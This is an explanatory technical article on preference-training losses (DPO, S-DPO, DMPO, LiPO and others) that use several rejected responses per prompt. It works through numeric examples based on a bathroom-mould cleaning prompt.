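# Training language models on several rejected responses per prompt

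## Why would a prompt have several rejected responses?

Preference training is a late stage in building a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Developers first train the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) on a huge body of text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. The model can now follow instructions, but nothing in its training has marked one plausible answer as better than another. In preference training, people, or another model acting as judge, compare responses to the same prompt, and the developers then adjust the model to make the better responses more probable relative to the worse ones.

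Each prompt usually comes with one preferred and one rejected response, but many datasets include more. If a prompt has one preferred response and N rejected ones, for a total of K = N + 1, a developer can keep only one rejected response or train on the whole set. The case for using the whole set is that a language model can fail on the same prompt in several unrelated ways, and a single rejected response usually shows only one or two of them. Judging whether this leads to better models requires some knowledge of how training on pairs works.

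### Preference data

A preference dataset is a list of triples: a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "winning" and "losing"). "Rejected" means only that the response lost a comparison, so it may still be a decent answer. *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (2026) adds that a response rejected for one prompt can be the better response to another prompt whose constraints it satisfies. For example, a 300-word summary is a bad answer to a request for 100 words but may be a good answer to a request for 300.

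Collecting more than two responses per prompt predates the current methods. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. The researchers then used every pair in each ranking (six pairs from four responses, 36 from nine) to train a reward model, a separate network that scores responses. When they shuffled the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, because pairs from the same prompt are highly correlated. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging their loss. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the averaging also stops prompts with many responses from dominating the training.

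### The objective and the reference model

With a reward model in hand, developers can use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce high-scoring responses. Some restraint is necessary, since a reward model is accurate only on text that resembles its training data. The standard objective therefore charges a price for moving away from the reference model, which is the frozen copy of the model from which preference training starts:

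$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model and $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The KL divergence measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and it is zero when they agree. The number $\beta$ controls how strongly this difference is penalized, so a large value keeps the model close to its starting point.

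Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to pursue this objective with neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from the known solution of the problem above:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The best model, in other words, takes the reference model's probability for each response and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. It is far too expensive to compute, so the formula is of little direct use. But taking logarithms and rearranging turns it into an expression for the reward:

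$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The remaining ingredient is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the chance that one item beats another. It depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it. What remains of each reward is the part that a developer can compute. Its usual name is the implicit reward:

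$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

with $\pi_\theta$ the model in training. A response has a positive implicit reward if training has made it more probable than it was under the reference model, and a negative one if training has made it less probable. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability for the recorded preference:

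$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the dataset. Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the step is proportional to $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w))$, so pairs that the implicit reward still orders wrongly count for more. Rafailov and colleagues note that the same derivation goes through with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings of more than two items. Nothing in the theory ties DPO to pairs.

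### A pair in numbers

*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) used $\beta=0.1$ for a chat model with seven billion parameters. When training starts, the model and its reference copy are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero, the Bradley-Terry probability is 0.5 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69.

Suppose some steps later the preferred response is four times as probable as it was under the reference model, and the rejected response one-twentieth as probable. The implicit rewards are 0.1 × log 4 = 0.14 and 0.1 × log(1/20) = −0.30. Their difference is 0.44, which gives a probability of 0.61 and a loss of 0.50. The weight on the next step has dropped from 0.50 to 0.39. For the probability to reach 0.9, the two probability ratios would have to differ by a factor of about 3.5 billion, which is only roughly 4 per cent per token if two responses of 300 tokens share the change equally.

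Only two responses enter this calculation. The prompt has countless other possible responses, many of them bad, and their probabilities change only because the model uses the same parameters for every response. Training on one pair may well lower the probability of a bad response outside the pair, but it may also raise it.

### Where the extra responses come from

A prompt can have several rejected responses because several models answered it. The best-known dataset of this kind is *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023). They gathered 63,967 prompts and drew four models at random to answer each one, for a total of 255,864 responses. The pool of 17 models ranged from GPT-4 to much weaker open models. To make the four answers more dissimilar, they also gave the models different principles to follow. They included models of several sizes from the same family so that a family's writing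 style would not indicate the quality of an answer. GPT-4 then read the four responses together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

Smaller datasets that use human experts follow a similar plan. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) has 2,243 prompts, nearly all with a single accepted response. It also has 5,329 distinct rejected responses from several models, an average of 2.32 per prompt.

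Repeated sampling from one model is cheaper. *Extensive Self-Contrast Enables Feedback-Free Language Model Alignment* (2024) samples 32 or 64 responses per prompt from its starting model to supply rejected responses. A developer can also keep sampling during training, so that the data consists of on-policy responses, meaning responses from the model being trained. The supply is then practically unlimited, but Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2025) observe in *AMPO* that many such samples are near-duplicates and add little to the training.

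Developers can also insert errors on purpose. *SeaPO* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2025) has a model rewrite good answers with a specified type of error, and *DiARC* (2026) inserts errors into answers to visual grid puzzles.

### How four responses become two

DPO usually trains on pairs, so a dataset with four responses per prompt has to be reduced to pairs. Tunstall and colleagues set the pattern with Zephyr. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they kept the response with the highest mean score as the preferred one and picked one of the other three at random as the rejected one. They chose at random, rather than always taking the lowest-scored response, to encourage diversity and to make the training task more challenging, since a mediocre response is harder to tell from the best one than a terrible response is.

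This procedure leaves out two of every four responses, about 128,000 in all, and five of the six possible comparisons among the four. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, object that it also discards the scores. Without them, a pair with nearly equal scores can't be distinguished from a pair with very different ones.

The recipe did work, however. Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 grades, compared with 6.86 for Llama2-Chat, a model ten times its size. The reduced dataset became a standard resource, and researchers still train on it. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), for example, uses a version with 61,100 training pairs. But Tunstall and colleagues aimed at helpfulness and left safety aside, so the result is weak evidence that one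 rejected response per prompt is enough to suppress every kind of fault.

### The hypothesis

The rest of this subject examines the idea that each rejected response shows one way to fail, so training on several might teach a model to avoid more of them. For example, a user might ask how to remove mould from bathroom grout. A good answer recommends diluted bleach and an open window, warns against mixing bleach with other cleaners, and advises keeping the room dry afterwards. Four bad answers might be as follows.

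| Failure type | Rejected response |
|---|---|
| Fabrication | Gives the right method, but credits it to a government trial that never took place |
| Faulty logic | Explains that mould thrives on damp, then concludes that the grout should stay wet |
| Unsafe help | Recommends adding vinegar to the bleach, a mixture that gives off chlorine gas |
| Needless refusal | Declines to discuss cleaning chemicals and suggests a professional |

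Suppose the random draw picks the refusal. The most obvious difference between the two responses is then that the preferred one gives cleaning instructions. The other three bad answers do too, and nothing in this pair discourages using vinegar. If the effect of training spreads to similar text, it could even make the unsafe answer more likely. If the draw had picked the unsafe answer instead, the pair would have favoured caution, and a refusal is also cautious. With all four bad answers in the set, a model that only became more willing to answer, or only more cautious, would still score badly against at least one of them.

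Gupta and colleagues formalise this idea. They group a prompt's sampled responses into clusters by meaning and take the worst response from each cluster, so that the training penalises a wide variety of undesired responses. In the theory behind their selection methods, they assume that making one response less likely also makes responses with similar meanings less likely. If so, a single rejected response suppresses only the responses similar to it, and a fault in a very different response needs a rejected response of its own.

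However, a dataset of single pairs already has plenty of variety across prompts. With some 60,000 prompts and rejected responses drawn from 17 models, a model will see fabrications, refusals and muddled arguments. If what it learns on one prompt carries over to the next, it may learn to avoid all four faults without ever seeing them on the same prompt. The hypothesis therefore has to make the stronger claim that training on several faults on the same prompt improves the model more than training on the same faults spread across many prompts, or at least that extra responses are worth having when prompts are scarce.

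Testing it also requires measuring coverage, the extent to which training lowers the rate of every failure type of interest on new prompts. Each type must be measured separately, because an average quality score can rise while one kind of fault becomes more common. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues collected separate labels for hallucination, harmful advice and failure to follow the instruction, but their reward model's loss used only the rankings.

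### Number, variety and loss

A developer who switches from pairs of responses to larger sets usually changes several things at once, and much of the confusion comes from treating those changes as one.

The number of rejected responses per prompt, N, is the easiest measure to count and possibly the least informative. Thirty-two samples from one model may all contain the same mistake in different words. Variety depends on how many types of failure the rejected responses represent, and it can increase across a dataset even if N stays at one. For example, a developer could pair the good answer with a fabrication on one prompt and with a refusal on the next.

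The loss is another separate choice. Given the four scored responses to an UltraFeedback prompt, a developer can train on the best response paired with each of the other three, on all six possible pairs, or on a single loss that contains all four responses. These options use the same text but weight the rejected responses differently. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, draw a similar distinction across the whole field between how a method samples its responses and the coefficient by which it multiplies each response's gradient.

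An experiment might switch from one random rejected response with the DPO loss to four responses of different failure types with a joint loss. If the model improves, the cause could be the variety of faults, the new loss, or the larger amount of rejected text per prompt. To attribute the improvement to variety, the experimenter would have to keep the number of rejected responses and the loss fixed, and compare four responses with different faults to four with the same fault.

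## How does a loss set one preferred response against many rejected ones?

A developer with one preferred response and N rejected ones can split them into N pairs and apply the DPO loss to each, or treat the set as a single event in which the preferred response beat all the others at once. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024) derived the loss for this single event in *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation* and named it Softmax-DPO, or S-DPO. They built it for recommender systems in which a language model reads the titles of films, books or artists that a user has already chosen and generates the next title. The data has one title that the user picked and many that the user passed over, so a loss that compares only two titles leaves most of the data unused. The formula doesn't require the responses to be titles, and *STAIF* (2026) uses it to train models to follow complex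 instructions.

### From a ranking to a top choice

The derivation starts from the Plackett-Luce model, which describes a ranking as a series of choices. Every response has a weight, the exponential of its reward, and its probability of taking first place is its share of the total weight. The winner then leaves the set, the remaining responses compete for second place by the same rule, and so on. For K responses ranked in the order 1 to K, this gives

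$$P(1\succ 2\succ\dots\succ K)=\prod_{j=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r_j}}{\sum_{l=j}^{K}e^{r_l}}$$

where $r_j$ is the reward of the response in position $j$. The data in question doesn't contain a full ranking, only the fact that the preferred response came first. Chen and colleagues therefore add up the probabilities of all the rankings that begin with the preferred response. With two rejected responses there are two such rankings. If the three weights are $w$ for the preferred response and $a$ and $b$ for the rejected ones, the sum is

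$$\frac{w}{w+a+b}\cdot\frac{a}{a+b}\;+\;\frac{w}{w+a+b}\cdot\frac{b}{a+b}\;=\;\frac{w}{w+a+b}$$

The fractions that concern the order of $a$ and $b$ add up to one, because one of the two has to come second. The same happens with any number of rejected responses. There are N! ways to order them, but the probabilities of those orders always sum to one, so only the choice of the winner remains:

$$P(y_w \text{ first})=\frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

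Here $y_1,\dots,y_N$ are the rejected responses. The next step is to replace each reward with DPO's expression for it, which is the implicit reward $\hat r$ plus $\beta\log Z(x)$. After exponentiation, the second part becomes a factor of $Z(x)^\beta$ in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it divides out, just as it cancels for a pair. The negative logarithm of what is left is the one-versus-many softmax loss:

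$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{\hat r_w}}{e^{\hat r_w}+\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{\hat r_i}}=\log\Big(1+\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{\hat r_i-\hat r_w}\Big)$$

With N = 1, the right-hand side is $\log(1+e^{\hat r_l-\hat r_w})$, which equals $-\log\sigma(\hat r_w-\hat r_l)$. This is the DPO loss, so DPO is a special case of S-DPO.

### One event or several comparisons?

The joint loss differs from the sum of N pair losses because the two imply different probabilities. Suppose there are two rejected responses and all three rewards are equal. The formula above gives the preferred response a 1/3 chance of coming first. In separate Bradley-Terry comparisons, it would beat each rejected response with probability 1/2, and the product of those probabilities is only 1/4. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) use this case in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* to show that the two losses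 differ.

The two numbers differ because both comparisons involve the same preferred response. The Plackett-Luce model is equivalent to a race in which every response draws a random finishing time, and a higher reward makes a short time more likely. If the preferred response beats one rival, it probably drew a short time, so it is also more likely to beat the other, but multiplying the pair probabilities treats the two comparisons as independent.

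The right loss depends on how the dataset was labeled. If a judge looked at all the responses and picked the best, the softmax loss fits, because it is the negative log-likelihood of that single choice. If N people each compared the preferred response with a different rejected response, they made N decisions, and summing the pair losses is reasonable. UltraFeedback is closer to the first case, since GPT-4 read the four responses to a prompt together.

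The softmax loss also assumes that the odds between two responses don't depend on what else is in the set. This assumption is Luce's choice axiom, from which the Plackett-Luce model comes, and it fits language models less well. Suppose a good answer and a bad one have equal rewards, so that each has a probability of one half. If a developer adds 14 paraphrases of the bad answer with the same reward, the good answer's probability drops to one in 16. The paraphrases would hardly sway a person who couldn't decide between the original two. The softmax loss treats each paraphrase as a separate alternative, which matters when the rejected responses are repeated samples from a single language model.

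### Reading the gradient

The gradient shows how strongly the loss acts on each response. Let $p_w$ and $p_i$ be the shares of the preferred response and of rejected response $i$ in the total weight, so that all the shares add up to one. A training step then moves the model's parameters in the direction

$$-\nabla\mathcal{L}=\beta\Big[(1-p_w)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\;-\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\Big]$$

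The first term raises the log-probability of the preferred response. Its coefficient, $1-p_w$, is close to one when the rejected responses hold nearly all the weight, and it approaches zero as the preferred response moves ahead. The remaining terms lower the log-probabilities of the rejected responses, each with a coefficient equal in size to that response's share, $p_i$. These shares add up to $1-p_w$, the coefficient of the first term. Yamashita and colleagues attribute this to the fact that raising all the rewards by the same amount changes no ranking probability. The loss therefore depends only on differences between the responses' rewards.

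Chen and colleagues write each push as a product of two factors. One is $1-p_w$, which is common to the whole set and grows as the implicit rewards depart from the recorded preference. The other is the response's share among the rejected responses alone:

$$p_i=(1-p_w)\cdot\frac{e^{\hat r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\hat r_j}}$$

In DPO the second factor is always 1, because there is only one rejected response. When there are several rejected responses, this factor determines which of them the training step suppresses most.

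The whole expression is also multiplied by $\beta$. Chen and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1 in their main experiments, ten times the value used for Zephyr. This choice affects how evenly the pushes are distributed.

### A worked example

In the example about mould in bathroom grout, the good answer is the preferred response and three of the bad answers are the rejected ones: the advice to add vinegar to bleach, the invented government trial, and the refusal. Suppose that training so far has made the model more willing to discuss cleaning chemicals in general, and that the implicit rewards are 0.5 for the good answer, 1.0 for the vinegar advice, 0 for the invented trial and −1.0 for the refusal.

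The exponentials are 1.65, 2.72, 1.00 and 0.37, and they sum to 5.73. The good answer's share is 1.65/5.73 = 0.29, so the loss is −log 0.29, or about 1.25, and the pull is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71. Dividing the other exponentials by 5.73 gives pushes of 0.47, 0.17 and 0.06. The vinegar answer, the only rejected response with a higher implicit reward than the good answer, gets two-thirds of the total push.

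With three separate DPO pairs, the push on rejected response $i$ is $\sigma(\hat r_i-\hat r_w)$, which doesn't depend on the other rejected responses. A third option is to compare the preferred response's reward with the average of the three rejected rewards.

| | One-versus-many softmax | Sum of three DPO pairs | Average of rejected rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.25 | 1.65 | 0.47 |
| Pull on the good answer (0.5) | 0.71 | 1.18 | 0.38 |
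| Push on the vinegar answer (1.0) | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| Push on the invented trial (0) | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Push on the refusal (−1.0) | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

The losses start from different values, so they can't be compared across columns, but the way each one divides the push can be. The vinegar answer receives 67 per cent of the push under the softmax loss, 53 per cent under summed pairs and 33 per cent under averaging.

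The softmax loss and the summed pair losses differ most when several rejected responses score far above the preferred one. If the preferred response has a reward of 0 and two rejected responses have rewards of 5 and 8, the pair losses push both rejected responses down with weights of 0.99 and 1.00, close to the maximum of 1. The softmax loss gives a weight of 0.95 to the response at 8 and only 0.05 to the one at 5, even though that response also scores far above the preferred one. The response at 5 gets a substantial weight only after the reward of the other has fallen.

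The two losses become almost the same function once the preferred response has a much higher reward than the rejected ones. If the good answer in the table had a reward of 5 instead of 0.5, the pushes under the two losses would agree to within 3 per cent. The choice of loss therefore matters mainly for prompts on which the model hasn't yet learned to separate the preferred response from the rejected ones.

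### Losses that average

Bai, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Finetuning Large Language Model for Personalized Ranking*, proposed the averaging approach, also for recommendation. In their task the model has to place an item that a user liked before one that the user didn't, and several disliked items supply the rejected responses. Their loss, direct multi-preference optimisation or DMPO, puts the mean of the rejected implicit rewards inside a single logistic function:

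$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DMPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\hat r_w-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat r_i\Big)$$

The normalising term cancels here as well, because the formula subtracts the average of N identical copies of it from a single copy. The loss pushes every rejected response down equally, with $1/N$ of the strength with which it pulls the preferred response up. Bai and colleagues argue that this is an advantage because it makes learning from the rejected responses more diverse and uniform.

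Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2026), in *Mult-DPO*, object that DMPO's average is ad hoc and doesn't correspond to the probability of any ranking. Both DMPO and the softmax loss can be read as ordinary DPO on a pair whose rejected response is imaginary. Under DMPO, that response's probability ratio to the reference model is the geometric mean of the real ones. Under the softmax loss, its reward is $\log\sum_i e^{\hat r_i}$, which is at least the highest rejected reward and at most log N above it. In the mould example, the good answer's reward of 0.5 is compared with 1.41 under the softmax loss and with 0 under DMPO. The good answer is therefore already ahead under DMPO, although the vinegar answer has a higher reward.

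This is a serious weakness if the aim is to suppress every fault. Suppose further training lowers the refusal's reward from −1.0 to −7 and changes nothing else. The average rejected reward falls to −2 and the DMPO loss drops from 0.47 to 0.08, which leaves a push of less than 0.03 on each rejected response. The vinegar answer still has a higher reward than the good answer, but training has nearly stopped pushing it down. The same change lowers the softmax loss only from 1.25 to 1.18 and slightly increases the push on the vinegar answer.

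Averaging has an advantage when labels are unreliable. Suppose one of the rejected responses is a false negative, an acceptable answer mislabeled as rejected. As the model learns what good answers look like, that response's implicit reward is likely to rise along with the preferred one's. The softmax loss will then concentrate its downward push on that response, while DMPO's averaging never gives it more than an equal share.

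Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MPPO*, combine averaging with a different reward. They drop the reference model and $\beta$, and use the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of a response:

$$q(y)=\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)^{1/|y|}$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Taking a mean keeps long responses from scoring low merely because they have more tokens. Xie and colleagues tried several losses with this reward, including a sum of separate pairs and a merged version, which was the one they recommended after their experiments:

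$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{merged}}=-\log\sigma\Big(N\,q(y_w)-\sum_{i=1}^{N}q(y_i)\Big)$$

The expression in brackets is N times the difference between the preferred response's reward and the average rejected reward. It resembles DMPO with a larger scale. The loss treats all the rejected responses equally, as Xie and colleagues describe, in terms of their rewards but not their log-probabilities. Since $q$ is a probability and not a logarithm, a small change in a response's average log-probability per token changes $q$ in proportion to $q$ itself. If three rejected responses have values of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.10, the loss pushes on the first one's average log-probability four times as strongly as on the last one's. MPPO's merged loss therefore acts more strongly on the rejected responses that are currently more probable under the model.

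### Does the softmax loss pick out hard negatives?

Chen and colleagues similarly conclude that the S-DPO loss inherently mines hard negatives, which are rejected responses that the model still scores highly. They describe these as the items that the model is more likely to output. Learning to reject a hard negative should help more than learning to reject a response that the model would never produce. Their conclusion rests on S-DPO's gradient, which gives more weight to rejected responses with higher implicit rewards.

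The implicit reward measures how much a response's probability has changed from the reference model, not how likely the model is to output it. At the first step, all the implicit rewards are zero, so the loss pushes on each of the $N$ rejected responses with weight $1/(N+1)$, whether the model would produce that response once in ten attempts or once in a billion. With three rejected responses, each gets a weight of 0.25.

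Later in training, the weights can even wrongly favor the less probable of two rejected responses. Suppose the reference model gives the vinegar answer a probability of one in a thousand and the invented trial a probability of one in a billion. After some training, the vinegar answer has fallen to one in 10,000 and the invented trial has risen to one in 100 million. The vinegar answer is still 10,000 times as probable as the invented trial. But the ratio of its current probability to its reference probability is 0.1, while the same ratio for the invented trial is 10, so with $\beta=1$ S-DPO gives the invented trial 100 times as much weight.

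Chen and colleagues note that the claim would hold if the reference model gave every response about the same probability, since the implicit reward would then reflect only the current probability. Their own reference model doesn't meet this condition, because they first fine-tune it on recommendation data for up to five epochs so that it learns which titles suit which users. The idea comes from older softmax losses for recommendation, in which the score directly measures how well an item suits a user, so a high-scoring rejected item is one that the system is about to recommend. That property doesn't automatically hold when the score is a ratio.

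There is still a case for measuring from the reference model, because the DPO objective penalizes any departure from it. Of two equally bad responses, the one that started out more common should therefore remain more common. On this view, a rejected response is hard if training has made it more likely, and S-DPO acts more strongly on those responses. This is useful when training against one fault makes another more likely, as in the mould example, but it doesn't help much with a fault that was common from the start and has barely changed.

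$\beta$ also affects how unequal the pushes become. In the example with ratios of 0.1 and 10, $\beta=0.1$ would reduce the hundredfold difference to a factor of about 1.6. A developer who copies the S-DPO loss but keeps a $\beta$ common in chat training will therefore get nearly equal pushes until the probabilities have moved a long way.

Response length also matters, because the implicit reward adds up changes in log-probability over all the tokens, so it moves further for long responses than for short ones. If training lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.01, a rejected response of 50 tokens drops by 0.5 and one of 500 tokens drops by 5. With $\beta=1$, the short response then gets 90 times the push of the long one. This matters less in recommendation, where the responses are short titles, than for essays or chains of reasoning.

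Developers can also get harder negatives by changing the reward. *SimPO* (2024) removes the reference model from the pairwise loss and normalises for length, so that a pair counts for more when the current model assigns a higher likelihood to the rejected response than to the preferred one. A softmax over several such rewards would give more weight to probable rejected responses from the first step. Another option is to use information from outside the model. *Multi-Preference Optimization* (2024) multiplies each exponentiated score by a separate weight, which makes the shares unequal even when all the scores are the same. In *Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (2025), a verifier for mathematical solutions selects the hard negatives and helps to set the weight of each pair.

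A developer can also keep the same loss and change the set of rejected responses. Zhu and colleagues draw new rejected items at the start of every epoch, favouring those with high weights under the current model, because how hard an item is depends on the model and changes as it learns. They found this worthwhile, which suggests that a softmax over a fixed random set isn't enough on its own.

### A limited push

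The pushes in the softmax loss add up to $1-p_w$, which can never exceed 1, however many rejected responses there are. With $N$ rejected responses, the total at the first step is $N/(N+1)$, which is 0.5 for a single pair, 0.75 for three rejected responses and 0.94 for 15. When pairwise losses are summed instead, the total has no such limit. Each rejected response starts with a push of 0.5, so the total starts at 1.5 with three rejected responses and 7.5 with 15.

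Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, removes some of this difference in scale. It divides each update by a running measure of recent gradient sizes, so multiplying the whole loss by a constant has little effect. But if the number of rejected responses varies from prompt to prompt, summing over pairs gives more influence to prompts with more rejected responses. Dividing each prompt's sum by N, its number of rejected responses, removes that imbalance.

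The softmax loss also starts higher when there are more rejected responses. Its starting value is log(N + 1) for N rejected responses, which is 1.39 for three and 0.69 for one. Chen and colleagues observe that S-DPO's validation loss falls faster and further than DPO's, which they take as a sign of larger and more meaningful gradients. But a loss that starts twice as high has further to fall, so this curve alone is weak evidence of better gradients.

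The ceiling makes the rejected responses compete, which is its most important consequence for the idea that several rejected responses can cover several faults. If a developer adds a fourth rejected response to the mould example, a paraphrase of the vinegar answer with the same implicit reward of 1.0, each vinegar answer gets a push of 0.32. Together they get 0.64, compared with 0.47 for the single one. The push on the invented trial falls from 0.17 to 0.12, and the push on the refusal falls from 0.06 to 0.04. The extra response adds no new fault but weakens the training against the other two. With summed pairs, the pushes on the invented trial and the refusal would stay at 0.38 and 0.18, although the vinegar answers would still take a larger part of the total.

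This effect can be considerable in large sets of samples. If 12 of 15 rejected responses share one fault and the other three each have a different one, the common fault gets 0.75 of the push at the first step and each rare fault gets 0.06. A set of four rejected responses, one for each fault, would give every fault 0.20, which is more than three times as much for each rare fault. Whether this imbalance is bad depends on the model, since the fault that appears in most of the samples may well be the one that most needs correcting.

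None of these losses acts directly on a fault that has no example in the set. The mould example leaves out the answer that the grout should stay wet, so that answer appears in neither the numerator nor the denominator and its coefficient is zero. Its probability can still rise or fall through the shared parameters, as with a single pair. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) warns that the probability taken away from a rejected response can go to other responses instead of the preferred one.

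In *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a version of the loss for models that work with images. It keeps the text response fixed and compares one correct image with several wrong ones. They suggest that if the only wrong image shows a green apple, the model might learn to reject green but still accept a pear, or an apple in the wrong setting. They choose wrong images that differ from the correct one in different respects, so that each kind of mismatch has a term in the loss.

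Adding the missing answer about wet grout does the same for the mould example, but it weakens the push on the other rejected responses. If the new answer's implicit reward is 0, it gets a push of 0.15. The total push rises only from 0.71 to 0.76, so most of that 0.15 comes from the other rejected responses. The push on the vinegar answer, for example, falls from 0.47 to 0.40.

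## What do full rankings, scores and groups add?

The one-versus-many softmax loss uses only the information about which response in a set is best. Many datasets record more. InstructGPT's labelers ranked up to nine responses to a prompt, UltraFeedback has a score for every response, and a test suite can divide programs into those that pass and those that fail. Several losses use this extra information, and they differ most in how they treat the responses between the best and the worst.

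To see the differences, suppose a judge scores each answer in the mould example out of 10. The good answer gets a 9, the one with the invented trial gets a 6 because its cleaning method is right, the refusal gets a 4 and the vinegar advice gets a 1. The implicit rewards are the same as before, so the model currently leans towards the most dangerous answer.

| | Good answer | Invented trial | Refusal | Vinegar advice |
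|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 9 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Implicit reward | 0.5 | 0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Share of the total weight | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.47 |

The one-versus-many loss would give exactly the same update if the scores were 9, 8, 8 and 8.

### Full rankings

S-DPO keeps only the first of the successive choices in the Plackett-Luce model. A developer who has the whole ranking can keep all of them:

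$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PL}}=-\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}\log\frac{e^{\hat r_j}}{\sum_{l=j}^{K}e^{\hat r_l}}$$

Each subscript is a response's position in the recorded ranking. Every term is a one-versus-many loss that compares one response with those ranked below it.

*LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) points out that Rafailov and colleagues mentioned this version of DPO but ran no experiments with it. *LiPO* credits an earlier method, PRO (preference ranking optimisation), with a more formal study of the Plackett-Luce model for language models, and maps PRO and full-ranking DPO to the same ranking loss.

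In the mould example, the three choices contribute 1.25, 1.41 and 2.13 to the loss. The last is the largest because the model places the refusal far below the vinegar advice, while the judge ranked the refusal higher. The three gradients add up to an upward push of 0.71 on the good answer, 0.58 on the invented trial and 0.73 on the refusal, and a downward push of 2.02 on the vinegar advice. The refusal gets a slightly stronger upward push than the good answer.

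This follows from the ranking, since refusing is better than telling someone to make chlorine gas. It also means that a rejected response's place in the list determines whether training suppresses it. The effect fades as the model learns. If the implicit reward of the vinegar advice fell to −5 and nothing else changed, the refusal would get a downward push of 0.37 instead of an upward pull. But as long as a worse response remains probable, a full ranking can encourage needless refusals, which matters to a developer who wants fewer of them.

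Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, use the same ranked data without the Plackett-Luce model. Their loss, f-RPO, estimates how far the distribution of better responses is from the distribution of worse ones. A response in the middle of the ranking belongs to both, because it is better than some responses and worse than others, and its weight in each depends on its rank. In a ranking of four, the second response has a weight of 0.33 as a better response and 0.08 as a worse one, while the third has 0.17 and 0.28.

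Haldar and colleagues prove that, at the optimum, such weights put the implicit rewards in the true order of quality. The model's actual probabilities follow that order only if $\beta$ is small enough for the rewards to outweigh differences in the reference model's probabilities. Otherwise the model can still produce the vinegar advice more often than the good answer, even though its implicit rewards are in the right order.

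A ranking also doesn't show the size of the gaps between responses. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two lists of labels, (0.99, 0.50, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.50, 0.49). The full-ranking loss treats them identically, although the second list is close to a three-way tie and its order could easily be noise.

### Weighting pairs by their effect on the ranking

LiPO-λ, the method that Liu and colleagues recommend, brings the scores back as weights on pairs. It comes from learning-to-rank, the field that trains search engines to order documents. A common measure of a search ranking is discounted cumulative gain, or DCG:

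$$\mathrm{DCG}=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{G_i}{D(\tau(i))},\qquad G_i=2^{\psi_i}-1,\qquad D(\tau)=\log(1+\tau)$$

Here $\psi_i$ is the label of response $i$, between 0 and 1, and $\tau(i)$ is its position in the list ordered by the model's current implicit rewards. A good response contributes more near the top because the discount $D$ grows with position.

If responses $i$ and $j$ swap places, only their two terms change, and the size of the change in DCG is

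$$\Delta_{i,j}=|G_i-G_j|\cdot\left|\frac{1}{D(\tau(i))}-\frac{1}{D(\tau(j))}\right|$$

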